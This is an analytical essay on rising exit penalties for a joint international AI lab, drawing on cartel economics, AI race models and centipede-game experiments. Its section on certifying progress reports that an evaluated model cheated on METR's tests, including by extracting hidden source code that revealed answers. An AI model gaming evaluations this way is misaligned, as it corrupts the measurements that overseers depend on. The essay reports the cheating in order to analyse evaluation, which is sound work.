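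### Lower temptations and later rewards

When the penalty cannot grow with the gain from leaving, the members can try to reduce the gain. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) consider firms whose demand changes from one period to the next. A firm gains most from undercutting the others in a boom, when demand is high and there are more customers to win. The punishment is lost profits in later periods, which will probably be more ordinary, so it does not grow with the boom.

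Suppose two firms could earn 100 together in a boom, or 50 each. A firm that cheats takes almost all 100 and gains about 50, but loses 30 in later profits when the cartel collapses, so cheating is profitable. The cartel can prevent this by requiring less restraint from its members during the boom, when the temptation to cheat is greatest. If it lowers its price until the boom brings only 60 in total, each firm earns 30 and would gain no more than 30 by cheating, so the agreement holds.

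The members of a joint AI lab could limit what a departing member takes with it. At stage 6 of the example, the expected penalty is only 15. If the lab gave members access to its work gradually, so that a departing member's chance of winning never exceeded 60%, leaving would bring 60 − 15 = 45, no more than staying. The same limit would also remove any gain from leaving at stage 5.

"Asking less" could backfire in a lab if it meant looser rules. A member with more freedom to use the lab's results at home would have less to complain about, but would also find it easier to finish alone. The cartel also has the advantage that the temptation falls again when a boom passes. In the lab the temptation keeps growing until the work ends, so any limits on access would have to remain until then and could slow the work down.

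The members could also receive their rewards later. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1994) study a company that invests in a country whose government can seize the output at any time. No court can stop the government, so the agreement has to give it a continuing reason not to seize the output. In the best agreement, the company invests too little at first and increases its investment over time, while the government's share of the returns comes mostly in later periods. The government always expects enough future returns that seizing the current output would leave it worse off.

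The six-stage example already works like this, because a member that stays gets its whole 45 at the end. If the lab instead gave each member 5 at each of the first five stages and 20 at the end, a member would have received 25 by stage 6 and would have only 20 to lose by leaving. If the prize for winning alone were still 100, the penalty would have to be 70 instead of 45. Early benefits might persuade states to join, but would make those states harder to keep.

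Holding back rewards has much the same effect as a rising penalty, because a member who leaves forfeits more as unpaid rewards accumulate, and nobody has to collect anything from the leaver. The rewards must be held somewhere, though, and if the host state holds them, each withheld payment gives it more to seize. Thomas and Worrall also study a relationship with no fixed end, in which further benefits always lie ahead, whereas at the lab's last stage only one payment is left, and it has to outweigh the prize by itself.

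### Compensation for harm or surrender of gains

The agreement could base the penalty on the effects of leaving instead of a schedule set in advance. The sum could depend on the harm to the remaining partners, which is how courts usually set damages for breach of contract, or on what the departing partner gains.

When one member leaves at stage 6 of the example, its partner goes from expecting 45 from the lab to having a 10% chance of the prize, worth 10, so the harm is 35. A leaver that pays full compensation keeps 90 − 35 = 55, still 10 more than it would have had by staying. At stage 5 it would also keep 55. At stage 4 the exit makes the partner slightly better off, so the leaver would owe nothing and keep 50.

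Compensation fails here because the example assumes that a prize held by one state is worth 100, while a shared success is worth only 90 in total, so a leaver can pay for all the harm and still profit. The harm would be much larger if a race after the break-up endangered both members or hurt countries outside the lab. Compensation might then be enough, if someone could measure the harm and make the leaver pay.

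A remedy based on gains would make the leaver give up whatever it gained by leaving, which is 5 at stage 4, 25 at stage 5 and 45 at stage 6. The leaver would then be no better off than if it had stayed, and a small surcharge would make it worse off. Remedies based on harm and on gains both grow automatically if the prize is larger than expected. With a prize of 150, the harm at stage 6 would rise to 52.5 and the gain to 67.5, so only the gain-based remedy would remove the whole incentive to leave.

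Courts have used gain-based remedies between governments. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court found that Nebraska had taken more water from a shared river basin than an agreement between the states allowed. The water was worth more to farmers in Nebraska than to those in Kansas, so Nebraska could have paid for Kansas's losses and still profited. The Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for those losses and to give up a further $1.8 million of its gains. Unlike the members of a joint AI lab, both states were subject to a court whose judgments they could not easily ignore.

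The main weakness of a gain-based remedy is timing, because the gain becomes clear only after the leaver has won, when its partners are least able to take it away. At stage 6, requiring a winner to surrender the entire prize would deter leaving only if the partners could force at least half of all winners to comply. That threshold is the same whether the prize is worth 100 or 1,000, because the remedy grows with the prize. If only two winners in nine complied, leaving would still be worth 70.

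Much of the prize could also be impossible to hand over. A state can pay money or share model weights, but it can't easily give up a military lead or make up for the time its rivals have lost. Sharing the weights early might still restore some balance, and it would be easier for partners to judge whether a state had shared them than to put a price on security.

### Who certifies progress

A schedule of rising penalties needs certifiers to decide when the lab has reached each stage. OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar question when they tied part of their contract to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In a joint AI lab, the certifiers' decision could be worth a large share of the prize. A member planning to leave at stage 6 would face a penalty 20 lower if the certifiers thought the lab was still at stage 5, and 40 lower if they thought it was at stage 4.

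That member has an interest in making progress look slower than it is. If it is the host state, it may also run the computers used for the tests. Partners that expect to receive the forfeited sum have an interest in exaggerating progress, although they gain nothing from doing so unless a member leaves. The lab's own managers might overstate progress to keep their funding. None of these parties is an ideal certifier, so the founders would probably look for an outside one.

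An outside certifier still needs access. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the model and its reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the report before publication. METR (2026) says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

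The founders of a joint AI lab would have to give the certifier stronger rights in the agreement. The certifier should be able to run its own tests and report to every member at the same time, without the host's approval. A member that blocked the tests could automatically face the next penalty.

Even an independent certifier with full access might not produce a single number. METR's usual measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR obtained very different results depending on how it treated these attempts:

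| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose the agreement set the start of stage 4 at 10 hours, stage 5 at 50 and stage 6 at 200. The same model could then trigger a penalty of 10, 30 or 50, depending on which of METR's three figures was used. METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best of its time. That is a sensible way to judge a model, but it would give a member facing a much larger penalty plenty to dispute.

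The choice of test conditions can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard setup designed to treat all models alike, and 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own methods for carrying earlier reasoning forward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% in the second setup even with reasoning effort set to "none".

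OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised the model's score on the public version of the test from 13.3% to 38.3%. A host that wanted to understate progress could do so without falsifying anything, by insisting on a plain, neutral setup and defending it as fair.

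ARC Prize now reports both results, because a neutral setup compares models more fairly, while the developer's setup shows what a model can do with the right support. The higher score is usually more relevant to an exit penalty, because a leaver would run the copied model with the best settings it could find, and those settings would affect its chance of finishing alone. Readers can also confuse the two scores. The news site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier model's score from the standard setup. An agreement would therefore have to specify the setup as carefully as the score.

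### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI made the most developed recent proposal for tying obligations to a measure of AI progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could change as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold.

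They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number means better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI usually reports the logarithm of this number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's figures a week earlier and argued that other developers should publish theirs.

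OpenAI's proposal uses the thresholds to decide when developers may continue, not to set exit penalties, but a joint AI lab could use the same measure for both. Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computing power, so a lab could not hide its progress merely by using fewer chips.

OpenAI's record also shows how hard it would be to base a schedule of penalties on perplexity. On its main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki said that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Founders who tied a penalty to 0.7 would know when it applied, but not how much a member could gain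 by leaving then.

The measure also misses progress made after pretraining, the initial training stage. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later training and teaching models to reason step by step. A penalty tied to perplexity alone would have barely changed during those years.

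In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity fails to capture. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. That suggests perplexity missed about half of the progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. A limit on perplexity would also give developers more reason to seek improvements that perplexity doesn't capture.

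Pachocki acknowledges this gap and several others, as Mint's *Explained* describes. Perplexity cannot fall far enough to bring log-loss to zero, because no model can predict every word of a text with certainty, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that limit, small drops in perplexity could bring large gains in ability. If so, a penalty that rose by the same amount for each equal drop in perplexity would rise too slowly just as leaving became most attractive.

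A joint AI lab could keep one test set and one method from the start, which would avoid some of the problems of comparing models from different companies. Companies train on different data and split text into different units, which changes their scores. Microsoft was able to compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same units and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, according to thezvi. A joint lab would still have trouble comparing its own models with those of a secret national project.

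A penalty tied to the lab's progress would also need a measure that is hard to manipulate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it would give no chance to words containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Real attempts to worsen a score would be less obvious. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures came from the company's internal code, so outsiders could not check them. In a joint AI lab, every member would need the right to repeat the measurement on the actual model, using text that the lab could not have trained on.

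OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will take "some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The company also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, which are the questions an exit penalty depends on most.

### When the yardstick breaks

If the project lasts several years, the founders should expect at least one of their measures to stop working. METR's tasks were too short to measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably under some scoring methods. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which left almost no room to detect further progress in that setup. A penalty tied to either measure could stop rising while the lab continued to advance.

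Using several measures would help, but the agreement would need a rule for when they differ. If it used the average, a member could reduce the penalty by weakening one result, whereas if it used the highest result, the member would have to suppress all of them. Using the highest result would sometimes overstate progress. Applied to METR's three estimates, it would put GPT-5.6 Sol at the last stage of the hypothetical schedule, contrary to METR's own judgement.

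Overstating the lab's progress does less harm than understating it. If the certifiers overstate progress, they raise the penalty only for members that leave. If they understate it, they can make leaving profitable and break up the lab. The founders therefore have good reason to choose the higher estimate when the evidence is unclear, although this brings back some of the harshness that a rising penalty was meant to avoid.

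The founders would also have to decide which penalty applies while members argue about how to replace a broken measure. If the penalty stayed at its last certified level, a member planning to leave could gain by prolonging the argument. Moving to the highest penalty in the schedule would remove that advantage. But the agreement would have to state that penalty in advance, so before the work began the founders would again have to estimate the most a member could gain by leaving.

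## What published models of AI races and agreements find

Researchers usually model the race to advanced AI as a game between two rivals, each of which chooses whether to hold back or push ahead. The rivals start out separate, so neither can leave a joint AI lab or incur a penalty for doing so. But a member that leaves a lab to finish alone makes much the same choice as a state that breaks an agreement to hold back. The models therefore help identify what the decision to leave depends on, and adding an exit penalty to most of them takes only one extra term.

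### How likely a leaver must be to win

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study an agreement that two major powers would police with tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. Each side either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once one side catches the other cheating, it drops the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Neither side gains by cheating first if

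U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, so a U(W) of 2 means that winning is worth twice as much as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe has a value of 0.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race also has a value of 0.

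The left side of the inequality is what a cheat can expect to get, and the 1 on the right is what it gives up. Aarne and Petrie suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P(doom) of at least 0.1. With exactly those values, the agreement holds if the first cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If U(W) is 2, that threshold drops to about 56%.

| First cheat's chance of winning | Value of cheating if U(W) = 1.5 | Value of cheating if U(W) = 2 |
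|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.62 |

The later a partner leaves the project, the further down this table its case falls. With the chances of winning from the six-stage example and a U(W) of 1.5, the agreement would hold through stage 5 and fail at stage 6. To deter leaving at stage 6, a penalty that the other partners were certain to collect would have to be worth at least 0.22, about a fifth of the value of cooperating. If U(W) were 2, the agreement would already fail at stage 5, and the penalty at stage 6 would have to be at least 0.62.

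So the result depends heavily on U(W), the number with the least evidence behind it. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. U(W) would be close to 1 for a state content with its present position. For a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, it would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much the state expected to hold under the agreement. If U(W) were 10, an 11% chance of winning would be enough to justify cheating.

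The evidence for P(doom) is a little better. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future the respondents had in mind, and could also cause smaller disasters. A P(doom) of 0.33 would bring the limit back to about 75% even with a U(W) of 2.

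If P(doom) is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a side that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning relative to cooperating, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 3, P(doom) has to exceed 67%, not 33%. So when the prize is very large, fear of catastrophe deters cheating less than the paper suggests.

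Aarne and Petrie expect monitoring to keep a cheater's chance of winning near 50%, because its rival could respond quickly. This is harder to achieve in a joint AI lab. A cheater in their model needs time to build a lead in secret, but a member that leaves a joint lab late in the project already has most of its lead on the day it leaves, so its partners could be months behind even if they noticed at once.

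The paper also considers chips that would enforce the rules directly. These make cheating harder, but a state that bypassed the controls could gain a larger advantage, since its rivals' chips would still be restricted. A joint AI lab could create the same problem if it banned its members from running national projects. The ban would make it harder for a member to prepare to leave, but if one left anyway, the others would have less AI capability of their own.

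States that are already ahead also need a reason to join. Aarne and Petrie think that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join. With their suggested values, it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08 and joining would be worth 1. It would join if P(doom) were about 17% instead of 10%, or if the weaker side offered it concessions worth 0.08.

The first limitation the paper lists is its assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to about 68%, because a failed attempt to win would be less bad for the state. The model also treats victory, catastrophe and cheating as all-or-nothing, although a state might refuse one inspection or do a little private research. Finally, it assumes that a cheating state with a huge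 lead cannot slow down to make its AI safer, so it may understate the appeal of breaking the agreement.

### When fear of catastrophe stops working

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a simpler choice, in which two countries decide simultaneously whether to develop AGI at a normal or accelerated pace. Exactly one gets there first. The first country receives A and the second B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, conflict or loss of control.

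Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Holding back is stable when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The country then gains 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the shared cost is 30, neither country wants to accelerate while the other holds back. If the shared cost is 20, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did.

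A late exit resembles acceleration that is almost certain to succeed. If leaving raised a member's chance of being first to 95%, the member would gain 36, and a shared loss of 30 would no longer be enough to stop it. The members would also need an exit penalty above 6.

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the comparison is between deploying first and letting the rival do so. The payoffs are:

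- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is each state's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. D drops out because the follower suffers the catastrophe too.

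For example, suppose V is 30, π is 80%, D is 100, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected value of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, while following has an expected value of −20. A state would therefore deploy even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the figures would be −186 and −200, and the state would still be 14 better off deploying first.

Greater danger can make a state more eager to lead. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. In the original example, following would then be worth −40 instead of −20, and the advantage of leading would rise from 14 to 34. A member of a joint AI lab that distrusted its partners' safety standards could see leaving late as the responsible choice.

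The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country considers what happens if the other holds back, so its own decision to accelerate creates the danger. Tan explains that his model begins after the race is under way, when the rival is expected to deploy by default, so a state cannot prevent the catastrophe by waiting.

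Tan's result also appears in the RAND model. If one country expects the other to accelerate, it loses c whatever it does, so it accelerates too. In the late-exit example, a penalty above 6 would deter a member that trusted its partner to stay, but the penalty would have to exceed 36 to deter a member that expected its partner to race. Members of a joint AI lab could begin by trusting each other to stay and later come to expect a race, without any change in the technology.

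In the RAND model, holding back is stable but not guaranteed. Abraham and colleagues call the situation a coordination game, Aarne and Petrie call a similar one a stag hunt, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma". In all three, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. An exit penalty can make that confidence reasonable, even when neither side currently wants to leave.

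### What changes as the end approaches

The RAND researchers also model a race with many rounds. In each round, either AGI arrives or the countries receive smaller benefits from the AI they already have. In the simplest version, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. The net gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, is multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round and divided by the chance that it does not. Holding back remains stable if the result is less than the benefit a country loses by accelerating in each round without AGI.

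With a shared cost of 20 in the earlier example, the net gain from accelerating is 24 − 20 = 4. Suppose that accelerating also lowers a country's payoff by 1 in each round before AGI arrives, perhaps because it loses access to a partner's models. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving per round, the gain in the comparison is 0.21 and the loss is 1, so both countries hold back. At 20%, the gain and the loss are equal. At 40%, the gain is 2.67, and both countries accelerate.

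A joint AI lab could use such ordinary benefits to keep its members together for years, but the benefits would have less effect as the last breakthrough became more likely. If accelerating brought larger ordinary benefits than holding back, those benefits would give members an incentive to leave from the start.

Threats of retaliation also weaken as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues find that the threat to accelerate permanently can sustain cooperation when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint brings better ordinary returns than mutual acceleration.

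The weakest assumption for studying a late exit is that the chance of AGI is the same in every round. Comparing a race with a 5% chance per round to one with a 40% chance doesn't show how countries act when they expect the chance to rise from 5% to 40%. They might begin to leave long before the danger point. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing probability to future research.

Tan argues that better information about rivals' progress could make a race safer early on but more dangerous near the end. If inspectors confirm that a rival is still far from a usable system, a state has time for safety work. If they report that the rival is almost ready, a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan describes this final rush in words but does not derive it from the equations.

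This danger is still plausible for a rising penalty, because the penalty depends on regular reports of the lab's progress. When a report triggered an increase, members would also learn from it how little time they had left to leave first, which is another reason to schedule each increase early.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that the approach of powerful AI can make a rivalry less stable. The first of Root's games between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, although both economies would grow faster if the countries cooperated. Root adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the outcome worse. Repeated play therefore helps less here than in the 2025 RAND model. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time and threaten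 both sides.

A preemptive strike on a suspected leaver's data centres would be a violent form of the early action that Powell's argument predicts. Fear of a strike could deter a member from leaving, but it could also lead the member to leave earlier and in secret.

### Deposits and a shared prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. In the first, which resembles an exit penalty paid in advance, each developer would deposit money with an independent custodian. A developer that deployed AGI without a safety certificate would lose its deposit. Only the leader would bear this loss, so unlike the shared catastrophe, it would not cancel out.

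The deposit would have to be large enough to make a racing state wait as long as a planner who cared about both states. Such a planner would count the catastrophe twice and deploy only if πV exceeded I + 2(1 − π)D. In the earlier example, the planner would wait until V reached (10 + 40) / 0.8 = 62.5, while a state racing for the whole prize would deploy once V passed 12.5. Tan calculates that a private liability of 2D, or 200 in the example, would raise the racing state's threshold to 62.5.

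Tan concedes that no company or government could post a deposit equal to twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment, and might work reasonably well for disasters that a country could survive and put a price on. But a state might forfeit any deposit it could afford in return for complete dominance.

The paper may overstate the deposit needed. Its formula assumes the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. But the scheme it describes would confiscate the deposit after any uncertified deployment, whether or not the AI was safe. If forfeiture were automatic, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would be enough, which lowers the sum in the example from 200 to 40. The deposit might still be unaffordable with a realistic estimate of global ruin.

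The second proposal is to share the prize. If the follower receives a larger share, S, a state loses less by letting its rival go first. Tan looks for the share at which a racing state would wait as long as the planner. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A racing state deploys once V reaches I / [π(1 − 2S)], the point at which leading becomes better than following.
2. Setting this equal to the planner's threshold, [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π, gives 1 − 2S = I / [I + 2(1 − π)D].
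3. Solving for S gives S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example, S* is 20 / 50, so the follower would have to receive 40% of the prize. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the share would rise to about 49%. The share never exceeds one half, because under an equal split a state gains nothing by leading and still bears the cost of deployment.

A share of the prize grows with the prize, unlike a deposit, so the founders don't have to predict the prize's value. It also reduces the fear of being deserted, as does paying a forfeited sum to the partner left behind. With an enforced equal split, a partner who left in the six-stage example would be only 5 better off at any stage, so a small fixed penalty would deter leaving.

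But someone has to make the winner share its gains. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance promise to redistribute exceptional gains from AI, and treats S as if states could set it by treaty. This is the weakest part of the proposal for a joint AI lab, since the promise could be hardest to enforce just after a member has won. The promised share is large enough but depends on the winner's cooperation. Tan recommends also using a deposit, which partners can collect but which is too small on its own. Together they would cover some of the gap.

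The model's symmetry is another limitation. Tan gives both states the same safety record in the basic version and the same loss from a catastrophe throughout. A host state and a small member with no data centres would have very different reasons to leave, and would probably need different deposits.

### Exclusion from future cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, extends Tan's model to a world where no authority can force anyone to pay. An intermediary helps pairs of rival AI developers share computing power, data and research, and charges a fee on each deal. The fee is "Pigouvian", meaning that it matches the harm the deal does to others, in this case by bringing AGI closer before it is safe. The fees fund safety research.

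Developers join because a deal is worth more than the intermediary's fee, and because arranging one without help would cost more. Two developers who have met through the intermediary might later deal directly to avoid the fee. The only punishment is exclusion from later deals, which Kapelko finds is enough to deter this when the players expect many valuable ones.

Suppose a developer can save 5 by avoiding its half of one fee, while each future deal through the intermediary would bring it 20. The threat of exclusion from future deals deters this if the chance that each period will be followed by another is only slightly above 20%. If the developer could instead gain 45 by breaking away to finish AGI alone, that chance would have to exceed 69%. Near the end of a project there may be no further deals worth having, in which case the threat of exclusion would not deter a developer from leaving.

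Kapelko accepts that the scheme must start well before AI becomes very capable. The fund grows too slowly to make up for a late start, because doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 30%. If some of the safety research also speeds up AI development, expanding the scheme can make the race more dangerous. A sudden breakthrough could come before the fund has grown large enough, and governments could ignore the intermediary in their own programmes.

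Kapelko claims that the race would lose its purpose once safety research had made catastrophe very unlikely, but the payoffs borrowed from Tan don't support this. In the earlier example, making AGI perfectly safe would raise the value of leading from −6 to 20 and the value of following from −20 to 0, so the advantage of leading would increase from 14 to 20. Kapelko assumes that the winner's monopoly would also disappear, but the equations don't require a winner with safe AGI to share its prize.

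If a joint AI lab succeeds in making AI safe, the case for a penalty for leaving could therefore become stronger. Members would have one less reason to fear a race, and the prize for winning it would more likely be worth having.

### A lasting lead or a brief one

All these models need an estimate of how much better it is to be first than second. In Aarne and Petrie's model, this determines U(W). In the RAND model it is A − B, and in Tan's it depends on S. The gain from leaving depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. Suppose that being first is worth 10 a year more than being second, and that leaving raises a member's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The member's expected gain from leaving is then 3 if the lead lasts one year, 24 if it lasts eight years, and 90 if it lasts thirty.

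Tan thinks the winner gets almost everything, because AGI could cheaply replace human mental work and design better versions of itself, so the leader would pull further ahead in research, industry and weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay has reportedly been influential in Washington, wrote that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". RAND's Jim Mitre was more cautious, telling a US Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon (The Washington Times, 2025).

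*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes and disputes a blunter version of the argument: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The reasoning in the quoted passage is that once a rival has used an AI system to attack, a country cannot retaliate by building its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of an AI race could achieve "complete domination". The winner would have to turn its lead in AI into economic and technological superiority, and then into military superiority over everyone else. If it failed at any step, the other countries could resist it, at least by acting together, and might catch up in time. If a member left a joint AI lab, the remaining members would already have experience working together and would have much of the leaver's knowledge.

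Abraham and colleagues also suggest that the second country could do better than the first by learning from its efforts. Their model also counts the benefits of using AI, which a country can get without having invented it. A country that left the joint project and reached AGI first might then have paid for a discovery that its former partners could exploit almost as well.

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is still that AI might speed up its own progress. Shortages of chips, electricity and factories could limit that effect, as could the time experiments take, and spies might steal the leader's work. Nobody has observed a country with AGI trying to keep its rivals from getting it, so the models have to make assumptions about whether it would succeed.

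The case against racing holds even if the winner's lead would last. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race for it would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the same assumption for part of their argument, and point out that countries with reason to expect that a rival would dominate them would have a motive to attack before it finished, especially if the rival could not credibly promise restraint.

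A larger prize therefore gives a member that leaves late more to gain if it wins, but also gives its former partners more reason to stop it by any means available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation is usually in a country's own interest, but concede that racing may be justified if its opponent is certain to race. They consider this certainty implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

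The dispute could cause trouble in a joint AI lab even if its members never settled it. Suppose one member expects a thirty-year lead and the others expect a one-year lead. In the example above, that member would see a gain of 90 from leaving, while the others would think a penalty of 5 was enough to prevent it. The others would have little reason to accept harsher terms themselves, and the member most tempted to leave would have a strong reason not to tell them that it expects a longer lead.

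## Laboratory experiments with growing stakes and a known end

The race models assume that each side works out what its rival will do and picks its best move in response. Experimenters have tested how far people do this in real-money games with growing stakes and a known end. Most of this work uses the centipede game, in which backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) found that real players did not follow this prediction.

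### Where players stop

For *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments and paired them anonymously, with partners in separate rooms. The first player could stop immediately and take $4, leaving $1 for the partner. Each pass doubled the total, and whoever stopped took four-fifths of it. The researchers recorded what players did at every move.

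| Move | Who can stop | Stopper gets | Partner gets | Players who reached this move | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 | 102 | 4% |
| 2 | Second player | $8 | $2 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 | 88 | 19% |
| 4 | Second player | $32 | $8 | 71 | 35% |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 | 46 | 59% |
| 6 | Second player | $128 | $32 | 19 | 63% |

If nobody stopped, the first player got $256 and the second $64. Seven of the 19 second players who reached the last move passed anyway, which cost them $64 each.

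Only 4% of first players stopped on the first move, close to the roughly 5% in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. But 95 of the 102 games ended before the final pass. Players were more willing to pass the further they were from the end, roughly as Rosenthal expected. For a joint AI lab, this gives less reason to fear that members will leave in the first year because they foresee a break-up in the last. It doesn't reduce the concern about the end of the project, since more than half of the players who reached the last two moves stopped there.

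Stopping early was usually a mistake. First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping, and passing paid better on average at every move except the last. At move 5, a first player could stop and take $64. Passing there was worth about $115 on average, given how the second players responded, yet 27 of the 46 players stopped. They could not know how many partners would pass at move 6, and passing would earn them only $32 if their partner then stopped. A member of a joint AI lab could likewise leave because it was unsure of its partner, even if the partner was still willing to stay. A penalty that clearly binds the partner would help to prevent this.

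### Two groups of chess players

*Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found the opposite in an experiment where highly ranked chess players played the centipede game. 69% of them stopped at the first move. All 26 Grandmasters, the highest rank in chess, who moved first stopped immediately. When students played each other, only 3% of games ended in the first round, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013).

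Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute the difference to what players believe about each other. A chess player who expects a strong opponent to reason backwards has no incentive to pass. In their laboratory experiment, chess players were less likely to stop immediately when they faced students, and students played closer to the theoretical prediction when they faced chess players.

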